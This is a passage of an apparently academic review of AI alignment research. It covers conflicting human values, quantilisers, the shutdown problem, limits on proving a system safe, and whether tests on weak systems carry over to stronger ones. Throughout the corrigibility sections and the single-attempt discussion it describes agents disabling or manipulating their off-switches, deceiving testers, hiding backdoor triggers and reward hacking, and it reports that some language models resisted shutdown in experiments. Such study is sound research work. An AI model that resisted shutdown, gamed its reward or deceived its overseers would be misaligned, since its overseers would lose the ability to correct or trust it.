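The argument so far assumes that there is a true value that the proxy can differ from. Großmann objects that human values conflict and do not define a unique target. Suppose three citizens rank three policies. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each citizen's preferences are coherent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the group's preferences are as incoherent as those of the diner in the money pump.

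Other ways of combining preferences also have problems. Großmann cites Eckersley, who used impossibility results from social-choice theory (the study of collective decisions) to argue that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement. He also cites Ge and colleagues, who showed that standard methods for turning many people's preferences into one reward can break basic rules of consistency.

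The values an AI system is meant to follow can also change, and AI may cause the change. Großmann suggests that widespread contact with AI systems could gradually make people more accepting of AI agency. A system scored on future approval could raise its score by changing what people approve of. Developers could avoid this by fixing the system's goal at today's values, but doing so decades ago would have preserved views on gender and sexuality that many people now reject.

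Gabriel and Keeling accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI with principles that a fair process produces. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. It does, but agreement on a process may be easier to get, since people who disagree about taxes often accept the result of the same election. Target shift is a harder problem for the proposal, because even a fair process draws on the opinions of people whom AI has already influenced.

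The dispute matters less for survival than for justice. Nearly all the competing views imply that AI shouldn't kill everyone, so a system could follow a compromise that many people dispute and still meet Yudkowsky's low standard of safety.

### Working with an imperfect goal

One answer to Goodhart's law is to keep correcting the proxy. In the city, a system that maximises spending on schools does only good until spending is evenly split, and people could then change its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can guarantee improvement if people keep choosing the attributes they currently care about most, the system wastes no resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it may waste resources, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once. They also consider holding constant every attribute the proxy omits, but say this would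 be difficult when those attributes are many and unknown.

These conditions become harder to meet as a system grows more capable, because much of a superintelligence's value would come from working faster than people can follow. Each correction may also help less than the last. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing gains.

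Maier and colleagues propose limiting optimisation itself, by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity. But if nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, nobody knows how early to stop. A very cautious limit might be safe, but it would leave the system too weak for the hard tasks it was built for.

Quantilisers, which Taylor proposed in 2016, limit optimisation more exactly. A quantiliser starts from a range of ordinary, mostly acceptable plans and picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 1 percent, rather than always taking the top plan. This makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a random pick from the whole range. If one in a million of the original plans is disastrous, the chance of picking a disastrous one is at most one in 10,000.

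The protection weakens as the task gets harder. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure cancer, a quantiliser selective enough to find it could also make a disastrous plan up to a billion times more likely than among ordinary plans, which makes the bound useless. Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy-tailed errors also applies, because it covers an agent that picks at random among all plans that score above a high threshold. Quantilisers therefore look most useful for work that people could nearly do themselves.

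A system could also remain uncertain about its goal. Suppose the city's system thinks there is an even chance that people value parks. It then maximises √a + ½√b, spending 8 on the other good and 2 on parks. If people do value parks, it delivers 4.24, compared with 3.16 for the system that ignores them. If they don't, it delivers 0.33 less than that system. In a model called the off-switch game, similar uncertainty gives a system a reason to let people switch it off. But the system must already consider it possible that people value parks, since it spends nothing on a good it is certain nobody values. Großmann adds that such a system would learn from human behaviour, which is incomplete evidence of what people value.

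Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that perfect alignment is incompatible with the autonomy and creativity that make a general system useful, and that people should expect no more of such a system than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. His standard is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

People live safely alongside imperfect people partly because one person's lapses can do only limited damage and others can step in. Minai himself expects an artificial general intelligence to be able to out-think humans, and warns that learning over a long life could erase its initial good behaviour. His standard also limits how often a system misbehaves but not how badly, and a superintelligence might do irreversible harm by misbehaving just once.

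## Whether a goal-directed system can be made to accept correction

An imperfect goal is most dangerous when nobody can change it. If a superintelligence let people correct its goal, the goal would not have to be right at the start. It would only have to be good enough to avoid irreversible harm before somebody noticed the mistake.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion of a corrigible system, one that tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or switch it off. It doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and any new system it builds is corrigible too.

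Most of the research concerns shutdown, the crudest kind of correction. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last requirement, a program that did nothing until it was shut down would be a solution.

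### Why an agent would interfere with the button

Suppose a system gets 10 points for finishing its work and none for shutting down. If there is an even chance that people will press its shutdown button, its expected score is 5 points. If it can disable the button for a 1-point penalty, its expected score rises to 9, so it disables the button.

Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem. Leaving the button alone is now worth 15 points on average, but making sure that someone presses it is worth 20. A system that can't reach the button might do something harmful to make people press it. Soares and colleagues prove that, in their model, the system will give up some reward to prevent a press if the shutdown reward is low enough, and to cause one if it is high enough.

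In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson accept the second problem and build on it. If an AI wants above all to be shut down and escapes human control, it will press its own off-button rather than harm anyone. They argue that the AI's incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button is less serious than it looks.

Penalizing deception and tampering does not remove a system's motive for them. A system with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for ways that the penalties do not cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

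### Compensating the agent

In the example, a shutdown reward of exactly 10 would leave the system with nothing to gain from interfering. But if its work started going better, 10 would be too low. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making an AI indifferent to the event that its controllers might trigger. Soares and colleagues examine a version that recalculates the reward for each action a that the system takes before people decide whether to press:

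reward after a press = S + E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

N is the value of the system's normal work, S is its score for shutting down properly, and E is the average the system expects. The system now expects the same total whether or not people press the button, so it will not give up anything to change the chance of a press. If people do press it, the system still shuts down, because the correction term depends only on what the system did before the press.

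This fails in two ways. Suppose the system writes software to control construction machines. It gains nothing by making the machines obey the shutdown command, so it will leave that feature out if doing so saves even a minute. People could then stop the system but not the machines. That result may be terrible according to S, but the compensation makes up the loss.

The compensation can also reward a system for shutting itself down after bad luck. Suppose N is worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the system only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of N given no press is 10, and the compensation gives the system 10 after a press too. This doubles its expected score without affecting the coin. A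 more powerful system could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the expectation might fix the problem with the coin, but that the problem with the machines was central to the method. They concluded the shutdown problem was unsolved. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) later designed a safety layer for arbitrarily advanced utility maximisers and proved that it works in "a large set of non-hostile universes". His agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, but a strong enough attacker could still break it.

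### Deferring because of uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the agent a positive reason to keep the switch. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a human decide. It tries to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. Suppose it thinks its action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options are worth:

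- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a human who knows the value: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, because the human stops the action only when it is bad. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

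The robot has no incentive to defer to a human if it is certain what its action is worth. If it is sure the action is worth 10, it gets 10 whether it acts or defers to a human who never makes mistakes. If the human wrongly stops good actions one time in ten, deferring is worth only 9, so the robot does better to bypass the human.

Human error can remove even an uncertain robot's incentive to defer. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e, which is negative when e is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. The robot then switches itself off, which is safe. A more confident robot can fail in a more dangerous way, by acting without permission. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9, acting at once is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e, so it acts without permission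 once the human errs more than about 18 percent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A superintelligence might view adults similarly. As it became more capable, it would probably become more confident in its own judgement and find more mistakes in ours, and both would weaken its reason to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The example of the confident robot shows that some uncertainty may not be enough.

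Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. That problem gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

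Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection: a system can be uncertain about its goal but still have the wrong rule for learning it. For example, a system designed to find out what gives people the most inner satisfaction would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot is trying to learn the right thing.

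### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley shows that weaker assumptions cause similar trouble. His First Theorem is about an agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
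- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It doesn't mind shifting probability between options it considers equally good.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

An agent will try to keep people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what happens afterward.

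This result would not apply to an agent with no preference either way. The Second Theorem shows that such a lack of preference will be rare if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. Suppose an agent with complete preferences looks for facts and can find from 0 to 5 of them in either a short run or a long run before shutdown. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If it considers a short run with 3 facts exactly as good as a long run with 4, it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that long run. Each long run can therefore be exactly as good as at most one short run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

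The Third Theorem shows that even a minimally patient agent will sometimes accept a loss now to control the button later, so the time and effort that tampering takes will not always deter it. The more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it will accept. This is a problem because people want patient agents for long projects.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley's proposed solution is to give up completeness. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music may still be unable to choose if the law firm offers another $100. If she had considered the two careers exactly equal, she would have chosen law for the extra $100. Thornley calls her kind of indecision a preferential gap.

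One proposal is to train agents to have a preferential gap between any two runs of different lengths, meaning that they prefer neither, while keeping ordinary preferences between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers 5 facts to 4 in a long run, but no number of facts makes it prefer a long run to a short one. With some further conditions, this implies that the agent never gives anything up to change the chance of an early or late shutdown.

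Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) ran the project's first test in very simple settings, described in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. The project then moved on to neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, where Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grids, with a button that delayed shutdown when pressed. They also trained four language models to answer questions about when they should be shut down. Their reward falls when an agent keeps choosing the same run length, so the agent learns to vary its choice while doing as well as it can within each length.

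The researchers found that the order of the answer options had partly caused their earlier results with language models, so they repeated those experiments with larger models and random ordering. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* summarizes the new results as of October 2026. On a measure where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing each of two lengths half the time, the trained language models scored from 0.65 to 0.88, while models trained with an ordinary reward scored below 0.06.

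A harder test let the models influence when they would be shut down, but doing so made their work worse. In one example, a model has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, which gives its work a score of 3, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, which gives a score of 9. It can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75 percent, but the effort lowers the scores to 1 and 7. Its average score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5, although its work would be worse whether shutdown came early or late. The kind of agent Thornley wants would refuse. The specially trained models chose to influence shutdown less often than the conventionally trained ones, by 5 to 20 percentage points. This is encouraging, since the training questions had not involved chances of this kind. But the models were small and were only answering written questions, so the result is weak evidence about how a system that could prevent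 its own shutdown would behave.

The proposal also has a drawback in decision theory. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of outcomes can't satisfy two plausible principles at once. The first is that mixing the same extra gamble into two options should not change which one an agent prefers. The second is that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers at least one possible result of the first to at least one possible result of the second. Violating one of these principles might be worthwhile to get a system that people can switch off, but it could make the system's behaviour harder to predict.

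Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that training an agent to be neutral about how long a game lasts makes it less useful in practice. Suppose the game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to get three more and collect many more coins. The trained agent will press the button only about half the time, however many coins it could gain. Cullen and colleagues count this agent as fully useful because they compare its result only with the best possible result for the length it chose. They acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

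Thorstad also doubts that the theorems apply to the situation that matters. His dog likes to eat things off the ground but drops them when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once people ask. An urgent request is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, and an agent that cares what people want will also care whether it has ignored them. Such an agent may not meet Thornley's condition about tampering. Some current language models have resisted shutdown in some experiments, but Thorstad reports that clearer instructions often reduce or remove the resistance.

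Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering, but he doubts that developers could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough. Thorstad replies that agents need this training only if they would otherwise be willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. The debate about power-seeking has not settled whether they would be.

### Making obedience the highest priority

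Another approach is to rank obedience above everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so no amount of success at other tasks can outweigh disobeying it. This solves the shutdown problem in the paper's model. But Soares and colleagues warned that a system told to give absolute priority to preserving its shutdown behaviour might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

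In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) seeks to prove that agents built around a set of safety values are corrigible. Such a proof assumes that the agent has the specified values, so for a trained network, developers would also have to show that training had produced them.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility the system's overriding objective. The system would aim to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it, and would do other work because they asked for it. Harms argues in *0. CAST* that training corrigibility as one desirable property among many is probably a bad idea. A system that also aims to cure cancer, for example, has a reason to resist anyone who would stop it.

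The plan assumes that corrigibility is a simple enough concept for training to instil, and that developers will not add competing goals. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal*, a post that restates Harms's case, accepts the first assumption but says that AI companies are on course to add competing goals. It presents corrigibility as a way to buy time and expresses uncertainty about whether it would work in the long term. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that there had been essentially no empirical work on the idea.

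### Whether coherence is the obstacle

These results don't show that a coherent system must be incorrigible. The robot in the off-switch game maximises expected utility and still defers. A system whose only goal is to keep certain people in control could also be coherent. Thornley's First Theorem applies only to agents that don't care whether they have tampered with the button, and coherence doesn't require that indifference.

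The results rule out a simple design in which developers give a system a goal about the outside world, add a shutdown button and expect the system not to interfere with it. The known alternatives either make the system less useful or require developers to instil something they can't yet verify, such as respect for requests or a lasting wish to be corrected. This supports the timing claim more than the impossibility claim.

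Corrigibility may still be an easier target than the whole of human values. A mostly corrigible system might help people find and fix its remaining flaws, unless one of them made it resist having that flaw fixed. How large a flaw people could repair this way is partly an empirical question, which the work Harms is calling for could start to answer.

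## What can be proved about a system before it is used

If developers could prove that a system would never harm people, they would not have to trust the methods they used to train it. Programmers already prove properties of simpler software. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) gives the example of a sorting program, which we can prove will put every possible list in order, including lists we have never tried. Agarwal and several others have used results from computer science to argue that no such proof is possible for alignment.

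### A program that computes first and does harm afterwards

A program only a few lines long could check each even number from 4 upwards and launch a missile if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody has found such a number or proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether even this short program is safe.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a given program would harm people. We could use it to find out whether any harmless calculation ever finishes, by giving it a program that runs the calculation and then does harm. That program does harm exactly when the calculation finishes. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

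Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. Problems that no procedure can solve in every case are called undecidable.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever output a lie. The theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program is written, such as whether it is under 100 lines long.

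### From all programs to one superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the argument about harm to conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Its theorem covers every program that can run on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that such a system could simulate any Turing machine on any input and could take at least one action that harms people.

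Containment here means having a controller that stops the system whenever it would do harm and lets it act in all other cases. People could be safe with a much weaker controller, such as one that allows only those actions it can prove harmless within an hour. The theorem implies that some controllers of this kind will block harmless actions, but it doesn't imply that any of them will allow a harmful one.

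A system that can run any program can still be predictable in some respects. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but without network hardware it will never send an email. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar objection in a forum essay. No procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, yet companies build reliable calculators because they only have to understand the programs they choose to write. They credit Sevilla and Burden with the point that the theorem does not apply to systems whose harmful behaviour doesn't depend on running arbitrary computations.

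Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the Turing machines that, for a given number of states, write the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, the best five-state machine known stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others seemed to run for ever, and nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled whether each five-state machine stops when started on a blank tape. People can therefore answer many halting questions, even though no single procedure answers them all.

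Alfonseca and colleagues consider restricting the kinds of programs people build, as engineers already do for train scheduling. They reject this for superintelligence because a machine meant to end epidemics or poverty must take in the state of the whole world. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think that highly intelligent systems will probably be able to simulate any Turing machine, and that developers have no promising way to avoid this. They put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is safe. That seems right, and it is a reason not to run a system that hasn't been proved safe, but it isn't evidence that nobody can build a provably safe one.

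They then give their own argument that no simple procedure can predict whether even one particular system would do harm. An intelligent agent, they say, can't know the result of its deliberation before it deliberates. If such a procedure existed, the agent could run it on itself and know part of the result in advance.

But one can know a lot about a decision without knowing the decision. A vegetarian choosing between pasta and ratatouille knows that she won't order steak. Similarly, nobody can predict which move a strong chess engine will choose, but its programmers can prove that the move will be legal, because the engine considers only legal moves. "Harmless" is much harder to define than "legal", but the argument doesn't depend on that difference.

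### Finite machines and slow checks

Real computers have limited memory, so the halting problem is not strictly undecidable for them. Agarwal concedes that present language models cannot simulate every Turing machine, because they read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. In principle we could check such a system by trying every combination of inputs, but just 300 yes-or-no inputs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

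Cleverer methods are often faster, but Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method that always gives the right answer is fast on every such network.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that full undecidability returns even in a finite world. It relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. Each structure is finite, but there is no limit on how large they can be, so there are infinitely many to check. If we set a maximum size, the question becomes decidable again, though it may still take far too long to answer.

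Agarwal combines the limits in a trilemma. No procedure can approve only aligned systems, approve all of them, and always finish in a reasonable time, though any two of these are possible together. An exact solver makes no mistakes but may take exponentially long. A faster method can avoid wrong approvals if it sometimes gives no answer. A test can pass every aligned system if we accept that it will also pass some misaligned ones.

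The trilemma follows from the NP-completeness result, assuming P ≠ NP. Agarwal also claims that a separate barrier would remain even if P = NP, because a fast checker can try only a limited number of inputs and some misaligned system will behave perfectly on all of them.

The example is a family of systems that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is above some threshold. A system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values. A single test at 0.05 distinguishes them, since the first system outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, which contradicts Agarwal's conclusion that no finite checker can.

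More importantly, Agarwal defines a checker as a procedure that receives the system itself, so a checker could read the threshold directly. But the proof considers only checkers that observe outputs, so the theorem is about testing rather than proof. Agarwal's own sorting program shows the difference, since people can prove that it works on infinitely many lists without trying them all.

Agarwal also reports testing a network of 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A fast, cautious method certified up to 49 percent of the region and became inconclusive by 64 percent. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the trilemma, but exact solvers can handle networks of this size, so the result mostly reflects how cautious the fast method is.

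### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), an unreviewed paper, makes the much stronger claim that five independent lines of proof show alignment through machine learning to be impossible. The soundest of them concerns tautologies, which are formulas that are true whatever values their variables take, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". Yao turns any formula into a system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is a tautology. Checking for perfect safety is therefore at least as hard as recognising tautologies, and no known method does that quickly for every formula.

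The proof also applies to systems that may make a few errors, but only if the permitted error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of bits in the input. A rate of one in a billion meets this condition only for very simple systems, those with 29 or fewer bits of input. Such a system has at most about 537 million possible inputs, which a computer could try one by one. Yao is therefore wrong to say that one in a billion is low enough for any sufficiently complex system.

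Yao also claims that safe networks have measure zero, so a network picked at random would have no chance of being safe. The proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters. But under that assumption, a network with margin to spare stays safe after any small enough change to its parameters, so the safe networks around it have positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies met the safety threshold.

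A third proof is meant to show that detecting a hidden trigger for catastrophic behaviour is as hard as breaking a code. But the trigger Yao constructs fires on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would find it 99.9 percent of the time.

A rarer trigger could be hard to find. Großmann cites 2026 work by Ball and co-authors, who construct language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. He also draws on Alfonseca, Agarwal and Yao, but he grants that these are worst-case results. His limited form of the impossibility claim doesn't depend on the faulty proofs.

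### Designing a system so that people can check it

The worst case matters less to engineers who can choose what they build. According to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), those who work with neural networks can either restrict the kinds of network they use so that certification stays feasible, or accept that in some conditions they can certify nothing.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building systems from a finite set of operations that have already been proved aligned, and requiring every system to stop after a finite number of steps. If we know the maximum number of steps, we can find out what the system would do with a particular input by running it in isolation for that many steps.

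It is easy to guarantee that a system will stop. A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its answers always stops, but it can still give a harmful answer before it does. It is much harder to find operations that stay safe in combination. For example, pouring either bleach or ammonia into an empty bucket is safe enough, but pouring both into the same bucket produces toxic gas.

Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple and co-authors proposed in 2024, is a more general plan. Großmann describes its three parts as a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, and the specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks that, according to the world model, the chance of an unacceptable outcome is below some limit. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so a very capable system could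 write the proof and a small program that people understand could check it.

An insulin pump might have a world model in which one dose lowers a patient's blood sugar by between 1 and 3 units, and a specification that blood sugar must never fall below 4. If the pump gives a dose only when the reading is at least 7, and then waits for the dose to wear off, it is provably safe under that model, because blood sugar can fall no lower than 7 − 3 = 4. But if an illness makes a patient more sensitive to insulin, so that a dose lowers her blood sugar by 5, it can fall to 2. The proof is still valid, but the patient is in danger because the world model was wrong.

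If ε is the limit that the verifier has proved and q is the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, then

chance of harm ≤ ε + q

Suppose the verifier proves that the risk is at most one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong. We can then be confident only that the risk is at most about 1 percent, and a stricter proof would hardly lower that limit.

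For a superintelligence, q could be large and hard to estimate. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a company improve how a drug binds to a protein. As far as anyone knows, this is harmless. A new pathogen later appears that relies on a similar interaction, and the same knowledge becomes dangerous. No model could have included a pathogen that did not yet exist. A system that searches through many plans is also likely to exploit errors in the model, just as it would exploit errors in a proxy.

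The approach looks most promising when the relevant part of the world is small and well understood. To prove that a program never reads a protected file, we need a model of the computer but not of society. Even that model can be incomplete. In 2018 researchers showed that programs could read protected memory by exploiting the way processors predict which instructions will come next.

### Agreeing on what to prove

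A verifier also needs a specification that people and the AI understand in the same way. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this could take. In the model, N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives. They succeed if, with high probability, their estimates for each objective end up within ε of one another. Nayebi proves that in some cases any method needs to exchange at least on the order of

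M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold, from 1/100 to 1/10,000, only doubles it. The minimum holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable". That follows only if the number of values is astronomically large, since the lower bound grows in proportion to that number. The bound is modest for a short list of objectives, and Nayebi recommends agreeing on such a list. Agreement also isn't the same as alignment, because an AI might estimate exactly how much people value each outcome and still pursue something else.

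Nayebi gives a method that reaches agreement between agents with limited computing power, but the upper bound on its running time is far greater than the number of atoms in the universe, even with two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances. This is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't show that agreement must take that long.

Nayebi also proves a lower limit for methods that learn by random sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ only about something very rare, they may need a huge number of samples to discover the difference. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when the number of possible states is very large. But people can test for rare dangers deliberately, as car makers do with crash tests, and Nayebi similarly advises concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. Nayebi considers alignment "tractable in principle" if people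 limit the objectives and make good use of the structure of the task.

### What undecidability implies for residual risk

Undecidability rules out an inspector who could take any system a company had trained and always judge correctly whether it was safe. It gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. If people insisted on a proof of safety before using any system, they would have to leave some safe systems switched off, and would lose the benefits of those systems without being put in danger.

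Nobody knows whether a system could be both provably safe and capable enough to count as a superintelligence, but the theorems don't prove it impossible. Even a perfect method of proof would leave the risk that the world model is wrong. Alignment research alone can't remove that risk, because the mistake would be about the world rather than about what the system is trying to do. Bridges carry a similar risk, since a sound calculation can rest on a wrong assumption about the ground. Engineers keep that risk small with wide safety margins and lessons from earlier collapses, but people might not survive the first failure of a superintelligence.

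## Whether results on today's systems will hold for much stronger ones

If nobody can prove a superintelligence safe before switching it on, developers will have to rely on what they have learned from weaker systems. Alignment researchers have reported considerable progress on them since 2025, but it may not carry over to a system that can do things no earlier one could.

### The single-attempt argument

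A bank can test a new cashier by leaving small sums unguarded and counting them afterwards. If he never takes anything, the bank learns that he doesn't steal small sums when someone might be counting, but it learns much less about what he would do if he could disappear with ten million. The bank can't test that directly, because if he failed, the money would be gone.

Yudkowsky makes an argument of this form in his list of lethalities, which MIRI publishes:

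1. Developers can safely test a system only where they would survive its failure.
2. Sooner or later, somebody will run a system that is able to kill everyone.
3. No test can remove the difference between these situations, because a test in which the system really could kill everyone would not be safe.
4. If the system fails at that point, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

He calls this point the "first critical try" and thinks most of the danger comes from it.

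More tests of the same kind don't help with step 3. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its developers can be 95 percent confident that it fails fewer than one such test in 1,000. But they have learned nothing about how often it fails in situations the tests leave out.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect new failures in much stronger systems. A more intelligent system has more options, and a fault that developers patched in a weaker system may come back. Some faults may appear only when the system has the opportunity to act on them. For example, it can't act on a plan to replace its programmers until a workable plan exists. A system may also start behaving well to deceive its testers. If this happens about halfway through the order in which alignment problems naturally appear, half of the problems will first appear in systems that are already deceiving their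 testers. "Halfway" is only his guess in the absence of other information, but the worry remains even if the true figure is a tenth.

The argument also applies to training. Developers can't teach a system not to kill people by letting it kill them and then lowering its score. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that it behaves the same way in dangerous ones.

Step 3 is true almost by definition, and step 4 follows if the failure is as bad as Yudkowsky expects. But the argument doesn't establish how likely the failure is, because a system can work in conditions that differ from every test. For example, the first passenger flight of a new aircraft differs from every test flight and is usually safe.

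### What people can learn beforehand

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky's list. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that they can't learn from experiments and failures beforehand, which Christiano rejects.

Christiano expects capability to grow gradually, with training continuing throughout, so no system has to make one drastic leap from safe to dangerous conditions. He thinks that before any AI can design molecular machines, others will have done something slightly less impressive, because training selects against systems that hide their abilities. He also thinks people can deliberately study deception in weak systems. If they can't solve it, he argues, they will die regardless of the other problems, but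 solving it would let them study the problems that deception would have hidden.

Yudkowsky considered deliberately producing problems early. He thinks this helps only if people foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work on the real system. He doubts that they will manage all of this.

The bank could follow Christiano's advice by raising the unguarded sum a little at a time. This would catch a cashier whose temptation grows with the amount, but not one who has decided to steal only when he is sure of getting away with it, because he would pass every test until then. Gradual progress is therefore much more reassuring about faults that grow with ability than about a system that waits until it is sure of succeeding. Christiano himself thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup.

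Small steps also have to be much safer than large ones, because there are more of them. Suppose a single jump to superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster. Ten smaller steps with a 2 percent risk each would have a combined risk of about 18 percent, which is hardly better. If each step had a risk of 0.2 percent, the combined risk would be about 2 percent. Christiano has some reason to expect the lower risk, since we can learn more from tests on one system about a slightly stronger system than about a vastly stronger one. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, which is mostly critical of him, also begins with the question of how gradual progress will be.

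Christiano's optimism has limits. He compares training to breeding humans for friendliness, and thinks a careful breeding programme would plausibly break down only far beyond current human abilities, a level that a superintelligence might reach. He also expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

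### Handing the research to AI

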